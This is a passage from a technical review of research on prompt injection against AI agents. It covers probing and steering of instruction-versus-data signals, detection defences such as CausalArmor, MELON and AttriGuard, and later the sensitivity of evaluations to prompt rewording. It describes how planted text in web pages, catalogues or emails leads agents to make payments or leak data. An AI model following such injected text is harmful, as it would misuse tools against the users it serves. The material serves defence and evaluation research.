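The method boosts whichever side is marked, whether or not that side should take priority. The researchers showed this with prompts in which, for example, a chief executive and an intern make incompatible demands. By boosting the side with less authority, expertise or support, they cut the share of answers that followed the other side from 31–61% to 8–23%. In these tests the boost corrected a bias, but anyone who controls the model could just as easily boost a user's request over a safety rule, and a program that marks the wrong span could do the same by accident.

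### Reading a signal and acting on it

A model may represent internally whether a piece of text is an instruction or data. *Readable Before Actionable* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether finding that signal is enough to steer the model by turning the signal up or down, and found that it isn't.

They first looked for the signal with probes, simple classifiers that try to detect a property from a model's hidden states. Each of 1,440 prompts contained a command such as "Calculate 24 plus 76", either as a request to execute or as a note to summarize, with or without quotation marks. In the hardest test, quotation marks accompanied one role in training and the other in evaluation, so a probe that only detected quotation marks would fail. They measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a classifier scores a random instruction above a random piece of data, with 0.5 for guessing.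 The probes reached 0.924 on Qwen-2.5-7B and 0.918 on Llama-3.1-8B, while a classifier using only features like length, punctuation and position reached 0.508.

So probes can detect the role, at least in this sense. But the prompts include explicit instructions for what to do with the command, and a model has to represent those instructions to answer. The probes may be distinguishing "execute" from "summarize" rather than detecting a more general idea of who has authority.

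The second experiment used activation patching, in which researchers copy a hidden state from one run of the model into another. Yu and colleagues made 100 pairs of requests, with one request in each pair needing a weather tool and the other a calculator. They copied the state at the last token before the model chose a tool from the weather run into the calculator run, and checked whether the model switched tools. They also split the state into its component along the role direction (the average difference between instructions and data) and the remainder, so that they could copy each part separately. For example, if the calculator run's state is 2 along the role direction and 5 along another direction, and the weather run's is 6 and 1, copying only the role component gives 6 and 5, and copying only the remainder gives 2 and 1.

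| Layer of Qwen-2.5-7B (28 in total) | Whole state | Role component only | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 12 and 16 | 0% switched | 0% | 0% |
| 18 | 100% | 82% | 4% |
| 20 | 100% | 96% | 6% |
| 22 | 100% | 98% | 7% |

The role was already readable in earlier layers, but patching it there changed no decisions. Two layers after layer 16, the same kind of edit changed most decisions. Yu and colleagues call this a gap between readability and actionability.

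Both requests in each pair were genuine instructions from the user, differing in the tool but not in the role, so the result doesn't show that the model chooses its tool based on the role. At these layers, the direction evidently carries more than its name suggests. The researchers claim only that tool choice is sensitive to the direction.

### Where an edit works on real attacks

For attacks, Yu and colleagues used AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents carry out ordinary tasks while some tool results contain planted instructions. Here they needed an edit that works without a donor run. They took a direction, measured how far the current state lay along it beyond the average for harmless prompts, and subtracted a multiple of the excess. On 96 runs, the position of this edit made an enormous difference:

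| Position of the edit (Qwen-2.5-7B, layer 20) | AUROC of the probe there | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 84.4% |
| Last token before the agent's action | 0.972 | 31.3% |
| Planted instruction | 0.842 | 28.1% |
| Random token | 0.504 | 83.3% |

The probe read the role best just before the action, yet editing the planted instruction worked at least as well.

The choice of layer mattered here too, but this time the later layer worked worse. Moving the edit before the action from layer 20 to layer 24 raised the success rate of attacks from 31.3% to 54.2%. Nearly all of the increase came from runs with three or more steps, where the rate rose from 38.6% to 84.1%. Editing the entire tool result at layer 24 brought the overall rate back down to 32.3%, which suggests that in long runs the model picks the instruction up again from places that a single edit misses. In a separate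 set of 192 runs, the original role direction distinguished successful from failed attacks better at layer 24 (0.835) than at layer 20 (0.727), even though the edit before the action was less effective at layer 24.

The most important result concerns the choice of direction. In 240 runs from AgentDojo's Slack environment, where an agent works with chat messages, attacks succeeded this often:

| Direction of the edit | Attacks that succeeded |
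|---|---|
| No edit | 34.6% |
| Instruction versus data, from the controlled prompts | 33.8% |
| Random | 34.2% |
| Successful versus failed attacks in Slack | 21.2% |

The role direction that had switched tools so reliably did no better than a random one. A direction estimated from other attacks in the same environment did work, and it still helped when the researchers left the type of attack they were testing out of the estimate (24.6%). The comparison with a random direction somewhat favors the other directions, because the size of the edit depends on the excess, and attacks probably cause little excess in a random direction. The edits that worked were large. With the researchers' multiple of 32, a state of 5 where the harmless average is 2 ends up at 5 − 32 × 3 = −91, far below that average. Even so, performance on ordinary tasks changed by less than 2 points.

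Effective directions also didn't carry over from one source of text to another. A direction from simple tool outputs cut the success rate of attacks through those outputs from 85.2% to 15.4%, but had almost no effect on attacks through Slack or an agent's stored memory. A direction from memory attacks cut their success rate from 62.4% to 18.5% and had little effect on attacks through other sources. Yet the probe could still identify the role across sources. Its AUROC fell only from 0.972 to 0.958 when the researchers removed the information about the source from the hidden states.

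None of these attacks were designed to get around the edit. When the attacks on Llama-3.1-8B were adapted to do so, 27.4% succeeded with the edit and 26.3% without it.

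## Detecting text that takes over an agent's actions

Most companies can't edit a model's hidden states because their agents run on hosted models, but they can check an action before the agent carries it out. Suppose a customer asks the kettle shop's assistant when a new kettle will be in stock. The assistant opens a supplier's web page, then prepares to send a 200-euro refund to an unfamiliar account. Nothing in the customer's question calls for a refund, so the web page probably prompted it.

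Prompt injection, seen this way, is a shift of influence from the user's request to untrusted text. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, write it as a statement about probabilities. After a successful attack, the request hardly matters for the next action:

P(action | request, tool results) ≈ P(action | tool results)

In an ordinary run, the left side is much larger, since an agent is unlikely to choose the right action without knowing what the user wants. A detector based on the formula doesn't need a list of suspicious phrases, because the formula describes an attack's effect rather than its wording.

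Such attacks also affect real products. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu et al., 2026) cites a 2025 report that an email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak sensitive information without the user clicking on anything. It also cites a 2025 study by Zhicheng Lin of how hidden text in scientific manuscripts exploited AI-assisted peer review. In a shopping simulation in *CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar et al., 2026), an attacker altered the product catalogue, and 89% of the attacks on an unprotected retail agent based on Gemini 3 Pro succeeded.

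The office and shop attacks work through tool calls, in which the model has a program send an email or make a payment. CausalArmor, MELON and AttriGuard all check tool calls, so they can miss an attack that produces only text, such as a biased review. He et al. explicitly exclude attacks that end in text. Zhu et al. examined 66 attacks that MELON had missed and found that 48 had reached their goal through the agent's written answer.

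### Comparing the request with the page

CausalArmor checks only high-stakes actions, such as sending a message, writing a file or running code. Searching and reading go ahead unchecked. When the agent proposes a high-stakes action, the software takes these steps:

1. Collect the user's request and the untrusted spans (each tool result counts as one).
2. Have a smaller stand-in model compute the log-probability of the proposed action with the complete prompt, without the request, and without each span in turn.
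3. Calculate how far each removal lowers the log-probability, and divide by the number of tokens in the action.
4. Flag every span that scores higher than the request.
5. Have another language model delete the instructions from the flagged spans and keep the relevant facts.
6. Replace the agent's reasoning since the first flagged span with a placeholder, and let the agent choose again.

Steps 2 and 3 are leave-one-out with log-probabilities. The stand-in, by default the open model Gemma 3 12B, is necessary because many hosted models don't return the probability of a given text. For the refund, with an action of 20 tokens, the (invented) numbers might be:

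| Prompt | Log-probability of the refund | Drop | Drop per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | −4 | – | – |
| Without the customer's question | −5 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Without the web page | −44 | 40 | 2.0 |

Removing the question makes each token of the action about 5% less likely on average, while removing the page makes each token about a seventh as likely. The page has the larger effect, so CausalArmor flags it and cleans only the page.

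Both scores are divided by the same length, so the division doesn't affect this comparison. The division does matter when a developer sets a safety margin. With a margin of 0.5, the software also flags a span that scores 0.6 when the request scores 1.0. Without the division, the same margin would be far stricter for a short action than for a long one.

The placeholder in step 6 is needed because the agent may already have written in its reasoning that it has to make the payment, and cleaning the page would then come too late. When Kim and colleagues left this step out, the average share of successful attacks rose from 0.29% to 1.75%. The same problem could affect the measurement in step 2, since deleting the page may change little if earlier reasoning already repeats the page's instructions. It might help to hide the reasoning before that measurement as well.

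A page can also score high for a harmless reason. Suppose the shop's owner asks the agent to pay an invoice. Without the invoice, the model would have to guess the account number, and guessing ten random digits alone lowers the log-probability by 23. With the invoice but without the request, the model may well guess that it should pay. The invoice would then score higher than the request, even though there was no attack. This may be uncommon, since the request usually scored higher in Kim and colleagues' harmless runs. A false alarm also does less harm here than in a system that blocks the action, provided that the cleaning leaves the account number intact.

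### Attack success, task success and delay

Kim and colleagues tested CausalArmor on AgentDojo with three attack templates. The table shows the results averaged over the templates and compares them with those of MELON and PromptArmor, which uses a language model to clean the tool results even when nothing looks wrong. Delay is relative to the unprotected agent.

| Model | Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks solved under attack | Tasks solved without attacks | Delay without attacks |
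|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 17.2% | 43.8% | 53.6% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MELON | 0.6% | 24.5% | 49.5% | 2.21 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | PromptArmor | 0.3% | 48.0% | 41.2% | 2.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CausalArmor | 0.5% | 52.7% | 56.3% | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | 8.2% | 83.8% | 89.4% | 1.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | MELON | 0.1% | 41.9% | 74.3% | 2.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | PromptArmor | 0.0% | 74.7% | 74.2% | 2.20 |
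| Claude Sonnet 4 | CausalArmor | 0.2% | 83.5% | 82.5% | 1.27 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 6.5% | 90.0% | 92.8% | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | PromptArmor | 0.2% | 83.6% | 77.3% | 1.78 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | CausalArmor | 0.1% | 87.7% | 86.6% | 1.22 |

All three defences stop nearly every attack, so they differ mainly in the other columns. CausalArmor was the fastest and solved the most tasks, because it usually leaves the text alone. With the two stronger models and no attacks, however, its task success was 6 to 7 percentage points below that of an unprotected agent, though Kim and colleagues describe the two as close. That loss may be acceptable for an agent that handles payments, but may not be for one that only drafts emails for its user to check.

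The simulated shop comes from a second benchmark, DoomArena, where the attacker is a language model that reads the conversation and rewrites the product catalogue to fit it. Over 115 tasks, each repeated five times, CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate from 88.9% to 3.7%. When there were no attacks, it lowered task success from 73.6% to 71.0% and made the agent take 1.38 times as long. PiGuard, a trained classifier that looks for injected text, let through 5.6% of attacks, but task success without attacks dropped to 55.1%. Task success under attack is not a useful measure in DoomArena, because the attacker can delete information that the agent needs.

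The stand-in model has to be large enough to catch attacks reliably. In tests with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, stand-ins with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion gave nearly complete protection.

### What the risk bound assumes

Kim and colleagues also derive an upper limit on the risk. For a run of T steps:

chance of a successful attack ≤ T × number of malicious actions × e^−(β + γ)

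Both β and γ are differences in log-probability. β is the agent's preference for the right action over a harmful one when the cleaned text is missing. γ is how much more the cleaned text supports the right action than the harmful one. If the right action's log-probability is higher by β + γ, the harmful action has a probability of at most e^−(β + γ). Multiplying by the other two factors sums this bound over all harmful actions and all steps.

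With 10 steps and 5 malicious actions, the limit is:

| β + γ | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.49 |
| 4 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.002 |

No probability can exceed 1, so a limit of 2.49 is uninformative. The sum has to be above 3.9 for the formula to give a limit below 1, and above 8.5 for a limit below 1%.

It is unknown whether real agents get that far, because γ is assumed rather than measured. Assuming a large γ means assuming that the cleaning works, which is most of what the formula is supposed to establish. As support, Kim and colleagues point out that agents solve ordinary tasks well and that flagged spans lose their influence after cleaning, but neither observation gives a value for the sum. β also has to be the smallest gap at any step, and an average success rate is little evidence about the worst step.

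The formula doesn't cover missed attacks. If CausalArmor flags nothing, there is no cleaned text to favour the right action, and γ can't be positive. The number of malicious actions is another weak point, because Kim and colleagues count tools, and a refund tool that is harmless with the customer's card is harmful with a stranger's account. Counting every possible account instead would make the limit useless. The formula explains why a wider gap between the right action and the harmful ones lowers the risk, but the measured attack rates are much better evidence that CausalArmor works.

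### Running the agent a second time

MELON requires only a second run of the agent, not log-probabilities. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a neutral task, summarizing the tool results and carrying out any instructions in them. If the tool results are harmless, this run should produce no tool calls. If a call from the original run closely resembles one from the second run, the agent was able to produce it without the user's request, and MELON stops the agent before the call takes effect.

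MELON doesn't raise an alarm just because the second run makes a tool call. Many planted instructions work on an agent with no competing task but fail to divert one that is working on a user's request, and stopping the agent then would only interrupt useful work. MELON also stores earlier calls from the second run, because the original agent may finish the user's task before it follows the planted instruction.

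In Zhu and colleagues' own tests on AgentDojo, the average share of attacks that succeeded fell from 16.1% to 0.2% with GPT-4o, from 15.8% to 1.0% with o3-mini and from 28.5% to 1.3% with Llama 3.3 70B. The second run roughly doubles the cost of calling the model. The share of tasks the agents solved under attack also fell by 8 to 10 percentage points, at least partly because an alarm ends the whole run, including the user's task.

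AttriGuard does the reverse of MELON. It keeps the user's request and weakens the outside text:

1. A language model rewrites every new tool result, turning structured data into prose and commands into reports. "Ship the order by Friday" would become "The text states that the order should ship by Friday".
2. The agent makes its latest decision again, with the rewritten results but the same earlier actions.
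3. If the same tool call comes out, it goes ahead. If only the details differ, a judge model decides whether the call still serves the user's request.
4. If the call doesn't come out again, AttriGuard blocks it and returns a warning, and the agent carries on with the user's task.

The rewriting should preserve the facts but stop the commands from influencing the agent. The agent should then repeat a call if it follows from the user's request, but not if it follows from a planted command. Both runs keep the same earlier actions so that they don't diverge for unrelated reasons.

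He et al. tested a simpler defense in which the agent always works with the rewritten text. With GPT-4.1 mini under one type of attack, no attack succeeded, but the agent solved only 54% of its tasks, compared with 67% with AttriGuard, probably because the rewriting loses details that the tools need. Milder rewriting, which only turned structured data into prose, let 12% of the attacks through.

He and colleagues also compared AttriGuard with MELON and with CaMeL, a system that makes its plan before it reads any outside text. They averaged attack success over four types of attack on AgentDojo and measured the time under one of them:

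| Model | Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks solved under attack | Tasks solved without attacks | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 16.9% | 42.7% | 57.6% | 11 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | MELON | 0.3% | 34.7% | 54.4% | 17 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | AttriGuard | 0.0% | 52.3% | 67.4% | 32 s |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | CaMeL | 0.0% | 42.5% | 38.0% | 165 s |
| Llama 3.3 70B | None | 15.5% | 47.7% | 59.8% | 14 s |
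| Llama 3.3 70B | MELON | 10.5% | 45.5% | 54.4% | 29 s |
| Llama 3.3 70B | AttriGuard | 0.0% | 48.0% | 54.4% | 41 s |
| Llama 3.3 70B | CaMeL | 0.0% | 39.3% | 37.0% | 105 s |

MELON did much worse with Llama than in its developers' own tests. The attacks differed, and the setups may have too, so it's hard to tell which figure a new user should expect. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, both outside groups found that MELON stops almost all attacks but leaves many of the users' tasks unfinished.

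AttriGuard's zero attack success rates are based on 882 cases for each type of attack. If the cases were independent, a true rate of up to about 0.3% would still be consistent with no successes. The evaluation also excluded 62 of the original 944 cases, in which the attack ended in text or the user had let the document decide what to do. Gemini solved nine more ordinary tasks with AttriGuard than without it. Blocking calls is unlikely to make an agent more capable, but AttriGuard also adds an instruction to make independent tool calls together, which may have helped.

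### Finding the planted sentence afterwards

CausalArmor can identify the tool result behind an action, while MELON and AttriGuard show only that something is wrong with it. A security team may want to find the exact sentence responsible. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested whether ContextCite, their method of fitting a simple formula to random ablations, can do this. They planted text in articles, kept the cases in which the model's answer changed as the attacker intended, and checked whether ContextCite gave the planted text the highest score.

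They report that it did so more than 95% of the time. This is roughly true of all the cases together, but the detailed results are less even:

| Model and attack | Cases | Planted text ranked first | Planted text in the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini, handwritten | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini, computer-optimized | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B, computer-optimized | 91 | 98.8% | 100% |

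The first two rows are rough estimates because each covers only about 20 cases. In one case counted as a miss, Phi-3-mini refused to summarize an article about a town in New York, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester's suicide instead of the planted text. ContextCite may have found the real cause, because the model also refused to discuss that subject without the planted text.

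This test gives no false-alarm rate, and ContextCite alone can't serve as an alarm because some sentence always has the highest score. In a harmless article, it's usually the one that answers the question. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore suggest having a person inspect the top-scoring sentences. This makes ContextCite more useful for investigating a bad answer than for guarding an agent, especially since it needs dozens of runs per answer. But it works on plain text, so it could help with a biased review, which the other three methods would miss.

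| Method | What it removes or weakens | Extra cost | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| CausalArmor | The request, then each tool result in turn | 22% to 38% more time without attacks | A model cleans the flagged tool results |
| MELON | The request | About twice the API cost | The agent stops |
| AttriGuard | The commanding tone of all outside text | About three times the time | The agent skips the blocked call |
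| ContextCite | Random sets of sentences | 32 to 256 runs | A person inspects the top sentences |

### When the user wants the document to decide

People often ask agents to follow a document, for example by saying "Do everything on my to-do list". The list then has more influence on the agent's next action than the user's request does, as injected text does in an attack. With GPT-4o, MELON raised a false alarm on 9 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, and in all nine the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source.

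Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms are correct, because an agent that follows unchecked instructions is at risk. Their argument is reasonable if strangers can edit the list, but a user who wrote the list will see only an agent that refuses to work, and may well turn the protection off. GPT-4o also solved 12 fewer tasks with MELON than without it, so the nine alarms don't explain the whole loss.

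In other cases, the user leaves only part of the decision to the document. In an example from He and colleagues, a user wants an email to go to Alice if a web page is in English and to Bob otherwise. The page may determine which of them gets the email, but it should not cause anything to be sent to Carol. AttriGuard should be able to distinguish these influences, because its rewriting preserves the page's language but weakens an instruction to write to Carol. He and colleagues think AttriGuard can't handle cases where the user leaves the whole decision to the document. Measuring influence can show that the document determined the action, but not whether the document is genuine.

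CausalArmor leaves this judgement to the model that does the cleaning. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, a user asked an agent to follow a landlord's letter, which announced a rent increase of 100. An attacker had added a demand for an unrelated payment. After the cleaning, the agent looked up the scheduled rent payment to raise it and ignored the attacker's demand. The cleaning model had to infer which instruction the user would have wanted, and one example doesn't show how often this works.

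### Influence shared between sources

CausalArmor removes one tool result at a time, so like any leave-one-out method it can miss influence that several results share. Kim and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest testing groups of spans in future work, though they found that in AgentDojo the decisive demand was usually concentrated in a single tool result. A first step that adds little computation would be to test one more version of the prompt, with all the untrusted text removed. A large drop in that version, with only small drops when each result is removed alone, would indicate shared influence. AttriGuard avoids the problem because it weakens all the outside text at once.

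When He et al. let attackers adapt to the defence, attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time against AttriGuard, but 25% to 82% of the time against the other defences they tested, including MELON.

### Limits that work without detection

All these methods estimate what caused an agent to attempt an action, and the estimates are sometimes wrong. Limits on permissions don't require such an estimate. For example, an agent without a payment tool can't make a payment, whatever it has read and even if nobody noticed the attack.

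The kettle shop's policy says that refunds go to the card that paid for the order. If this rule is only a sentence in the prompt, other text could outweigh it. If the refund software enforces the rule and accepts only an order number from the assistant, the 200 euros can't reach a stranger's account. This works equally well when the assistant misreads something without any attack. An attack could still trigger an undeserved refund, but the money would go to a known customer, and the loss couldn't exceed the price of the order.

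Restricting the list of tools isn't always enough, because some attacks misuse a tool that the user's task also needs. The limits then have to cover the details of the call, such as the recipient and the amount. Limits that are too tight can also keep the agent from completing ordinary tasks. When Zhu and colleagues had o3-mini choose the permitted tools for each of its own tasks, it excluded so many that its success on ordinary tasks fell from 58% to 4%. CaMeL's strict separation of planning and reading stopped every attack in He and colleagues' tests, but Gemini 2.5 Flash solved a third fewer ordinary tasks with it and took 14 times as long.

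Kim and colleagues advise against relying on CausalArmor alone and recommend combining it with narrow permissions, logging and user confirmation for risky actions. For suspicious tool calls, He and colleagues suggest asking the user instead of blocking the call. Attribution could make such questions easier to answer. For example, the shop's owner would have enough information to refuse a payment if told that the assistant is about to send 200 euros to a new account, apparently because of a supplier's web page.

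## Getting results that hold when the prompt is reworded

Some edits to a prompt shouldn't affect the answer, such as replacing a comma with a semicolon, shortening "Question:" to "Q:", or reordering the examples. In 2023, Melanie Sclar and colleagues reported that changing only the format could shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points on some tasks. Those models are long out of date, but researchers still cite the figure and disagree about how much of the problem is real.

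### One character between the examples

A prompt for a multiple-choice test usually contains a few solved examples before the real question. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, changed only the character that separates these examples. They tried 30 separators, including the line break, the comma and the question mark, on MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science) and CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge). These are the lowest and highest accuracies in percent:

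| Model | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.7 to 52.0 | 41.9 to 47.7 | 22.3 to 51.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 30.8 to 60.2 | 59.2 to 69.7 | 65.0 to 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.1 to 65.0 | 47.0 to 48.8 | 77.6 to 82.6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 64.2 to 80.2 | 67.2 to 69.8 | 35.0 to 74.9 |

Gemma's MMLU score varied by 29 points across the 30 separators, and its worst score was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Larger models weren't reliably more stable, since the large Llama model varied more than the small one on CommonsenseQA. But the standard deviation of Gemma's scores was only 6 points, so most pairs of separators differ much less than the best and the worst.

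When the three small models tested by Su and colleagues all use the same separator, Qwen has the highest MMLU score with 25 of the 30 separators and Gemma with the other five. Llama never leads, so these scores don't support the paper's claim that a choice of separator can put any model in the lead.

Familiarity may partly explain why some separators work better than others. The line break, one of the two best separators overall, was also by far the most common in a public collection of training conversations that the researchers examined. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on looking up a key in a list, and its accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. Using a line break instead of a space raised the correct key's score by 25%. The paper calls this an attention score, but the researchers computed it by ablation, so it measures the key's influence on the answer.

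The order of the examples matters too. In a 2022 study by Yao Lu and colleagues, cited by Su and colleagues, reordering the same examples caused large swings in accuracy, and the best order for one model often didn't work for another. Later work found much smaller effects in prompts with hundreds of examples. Research cited in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (Janeiro, Videau and colleagues, 2026) found that models can also be biased toward certain option letters, such as A. An experimenter can balance out this bias by moving the correct answer through all the positions.

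### A correct answer marked wrong

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity to rewording comes from the scoring. One common scoring program looks for an exact match with a stored answer. If that answer is "carbon dioxide" and the model writes "CO2", the program marks a correct answer wrong. A different prompt template might elicit the full name, and accuracy would then seem to depend on the template.

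Another common method compares the probabilities of the answer options without letting the model write anything. Suppose the correct option is C. After one template, the model gives "C" a probability of 0.90 as the next token. After another, it would write "The answer is C", so "The" has a probability of 0.95, "B" has 0.02 and "C" has 0.01. The program compares only the letters and records B, although the model would have chosen C both times. (These numbers are invented.)

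Hua and colleagues ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 templates, which varied the instructions, the labels of the options and the way of asking for an answer. They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash compare each written answer with the correct one. For Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge, probability scoring gave accuracies from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also reports a range of 17 points after rescoring, but with 12 templates that would require a standard deviation of at least 3.5. A range of 1.7 would fit.)

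The rankings also became more stable. For four open models on ARC-Challenge, the average rank correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a set of much harder questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50, so better scoring didn't remove all the instability. On mathematics problems, a program that recognized equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge's, so a judge isn't always necessary.

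People who checked a sample of the answers mostly agreed with the judge. Correctness was the same under all 12 templates for 73% of the questions, which Hua and colleagues present as evidence that templates hardly matter. For the other 27%, however, at least one template changed whether the answer was right, and on GPQA that share was 48%. Even when average accuracy is stable, the choice of template can affect whether a customer who asks one question gets the right answer.

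### Rewording the questions and the options

Changing the template around a question is a milder test than changing the question itself. Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, had Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B paraphrase about 600 science questions for each other. The models answered with a letter, so scoring didn't require matching free text. Accuracy fell by 10 points for Mistral on the easier questions and by 6 or 7 points in the other three comparisons.

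Some of these drops probably come from bad paraphrases. The automatic checks tested only whether a paraphrase was non-empty, different from the original and long enough. Navarro Carranza found that the paraphrasing model sometimes added or left out information. A damaged question is more likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one than the reverse, so these mistakes lower the average. Navarro Carranza also attributes some errors to the strict answer format, and suggests that the models may have seen the original questions in training.

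Janeiro and colleagues studied the wording of the answer options. They trained English and Spanish models on the same documents, translated from one language to the other, so the models should have had about the same knowledge. Under probability scoring, the English model with 1 billion parameters still scored 2.3 points higher than its Spanish counterpart on ARC-Easy. The researchers also trained a second English model on text translated into Spanish and back. It scored 4.4 points below the first on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation, although both models were trained on the same content in the same language.

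Their method, ParaEval, gives every option, right or wrong, up to six phrasings:

score of an option = highest log-probability among its phrasings

The option with the highest score becomes the answer. This cut the first gap from 2.3 to 0.3 points and turned the second into a 1.3-point lead for the retranslated model. Paraphrasing has to cover all the options. When the researchers used the best paraphrase for the correct answer only, accuracy on the ARC questions rose by 8 to 14 points. However, an option with several chances to score well would gain something even if the differences between phrasings were random.

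These results look contradictory partly because the studies changed different things:

| Study | What changed | Scoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Separator between examples | Option probabilities for the open models | 2 to 40 points between best and worst |
| Hua and colleagues | Template around the question | Judge reads the written answer | Standard deviation of 0.5 to 2 points on ARC-Challenge |
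| Navarro Carranza | Question | Letter in the written answer | 6 to 10 points lower |
| Janeiro and colleagues | Answer options | Option probabilities | Gaps between matched models mostly shrink |

The choice of test protocol can change a result more than the effect being studied does. Qwen2.5-7B got 89% of the original ARC-Challenge school science questions right in Navarro Carranza's test and between 47% and 49% in Su and colleagues' test. Since the model was the same, the gap must come from differences between the tests, which used different prompts and probably different questions.

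The evidence supports Hua and colleagues on average scores under reworded templates. It doesn't show that their explanation also applies to separators, because Su and colleagues didn't have their open models write out answers for a judge to read. They did score GPT-4o's written answers, and its MMLU accuracy ranged from 33% with a question mark as the separator to 79% with an at sign, though 28 of the 30 separators gave at least 61%. Su and colleagues also had to write their own search pattern to find the answer letters after the standard one failed. Without the raw answers, it's hard to tell how much of the drop came from GPT-4o answering worse and how much from the search pattern missing its answers.

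The studies also don't settle how sensitive the newest models are, since most of them used models from 2024. *Brittlebench* (2026), which covers both open and commercial models, found that edits that didn't change a prompt's meaning could lower benchmark performance by up to about 21%. Janeiro and colleagues, citing the same work, give a maximum of 12% for frontier models. Even 12% is too large to ignore when comparing two models whose scores are a few points apart.

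### When a model grades other models

Using a judge to fix the scoring introduces another prompt, the judge's instructions. Hua and colleagues' judge had an easy task because it saw the correct answer, and replacing it with GPT-4o-mini barely changed the results. Many judges instead rate qualities such as helpfulness, or whether a reply is understandable. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) tested how much these verdicts depend on the wording of the judge's prompt. They used five models as judges on 12 datasets, each with an original prompt and four paraphrases.

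They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for complete agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance:

| What varied | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Nothing, five runs at almost zero temperature | 0.89 |
| Nothing, five runs at temperature 0.7 | 0.39 |
| Wording of the prompt, at almost zero temperature | 0.40 |
| Human raters with the same reworded instructions | 0.80 |

(The third figure is the average in the paper's table; the text gives 0.24.) Rewording therefore caused about as much disagreement as running the same prompt repeatedly at a common temperature setting. The judges were most consistent when checking whether an answer followed from a source (0.69) and least consistent when rating the general quality of a dialogue reply (0.26).

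Some of the disagreement may be legitimate. One prompt asks whether a response is "understandable", and its paraphrase asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A response can be understandable without being easy to read, so a careful judge might answer yes to the first and no to the second. People who compared the prompts rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100. Still, human raters using these prompts agreed with each other far more than the models did.

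The wording can also change which model ranks first. When the judge rated the correctness of four models' answers to questions about a text, 43% of the rank positions changed between prompts, and one model ranged from first to last. In one of the dialogue tests, the ranking never changed, which is surprising because the judges' individual verdicts were less consistent on dialogue than on correctness. The four models may have been so close in correctness that a few changed verdicts reordered them.

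Combining the verdicts from all five prompts helped. The next table shows the correlation with human ratings on three datasets:

| Dataset | Original prompt | Average of five | Only answers with a majority | Majority, otherwise average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPHELD | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Subasic and colleagues recommend the method in the fourth column, which requires more than half of the prompts to give the same rating. But this leaves out the answers on which the prompts disagree, which are probably the hardest to rate. The last column includes them, and there plain averaging does better on two of the three datasets, so averaging is the safer choice when every answer needs a rating. The researchers didn't compare it with five runs of a single prompt at a higher temperature, so part of the benefit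 may come from judging five times and not from the different wordings.

### A test with several wordings

The same precautions apply to any comparison of models or prompts.

1. Check the scorer. Read some of the answers that it marked wrong under each wording, and correct the program before going on.
2. Write the wordings before seeing any results, and verify that they mean the same.
3. Run every wording on the same items with every model.
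4. Run one wording several times to see how much the score varies without any change.
5. Report the mean, the lowest and the highest score, and the number of wordings. A range over 30 wordings will usually be wider than a range over five.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) gives a strict example of the second step, the check. Gemini 3.8 Flash reworded 285 prompts about choices between protecting a living being and an object, under instructions to keep the numbers, setting and order of options the same. Two judge models then checked each rewrite, and the researchers excluded it if either model objected. They read 50 of the remaining 262 and found no change of meaning. None of the four models they tested showed a reliable difference in behavior on the accepted rewrites.

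Developers can measure prompt sensitivity without knowing the correct answers, as Errica (2025) points out in *What Did I Do Wrong?*, but they can't tell whether rewording the prompt improved the model's answers.

Suppose the kettle shop is choosing between two models for its assistant. It has 200 customer messages with known correct decisions and five wordings of the same instructions. A program reads "Yes" or "No" from the start of each reply. In invented numbers, the shares of correct decisions are:

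| Wording | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 82% |
| 2 | 83% | 84% |
| 3 | 85% | 83% |
| 4 | 71% | 83% |
| 5 | 84% | 81% |
| Mean | 81.8% | 82.6% |
| Range | 71% to 86% | 81% to 84% |

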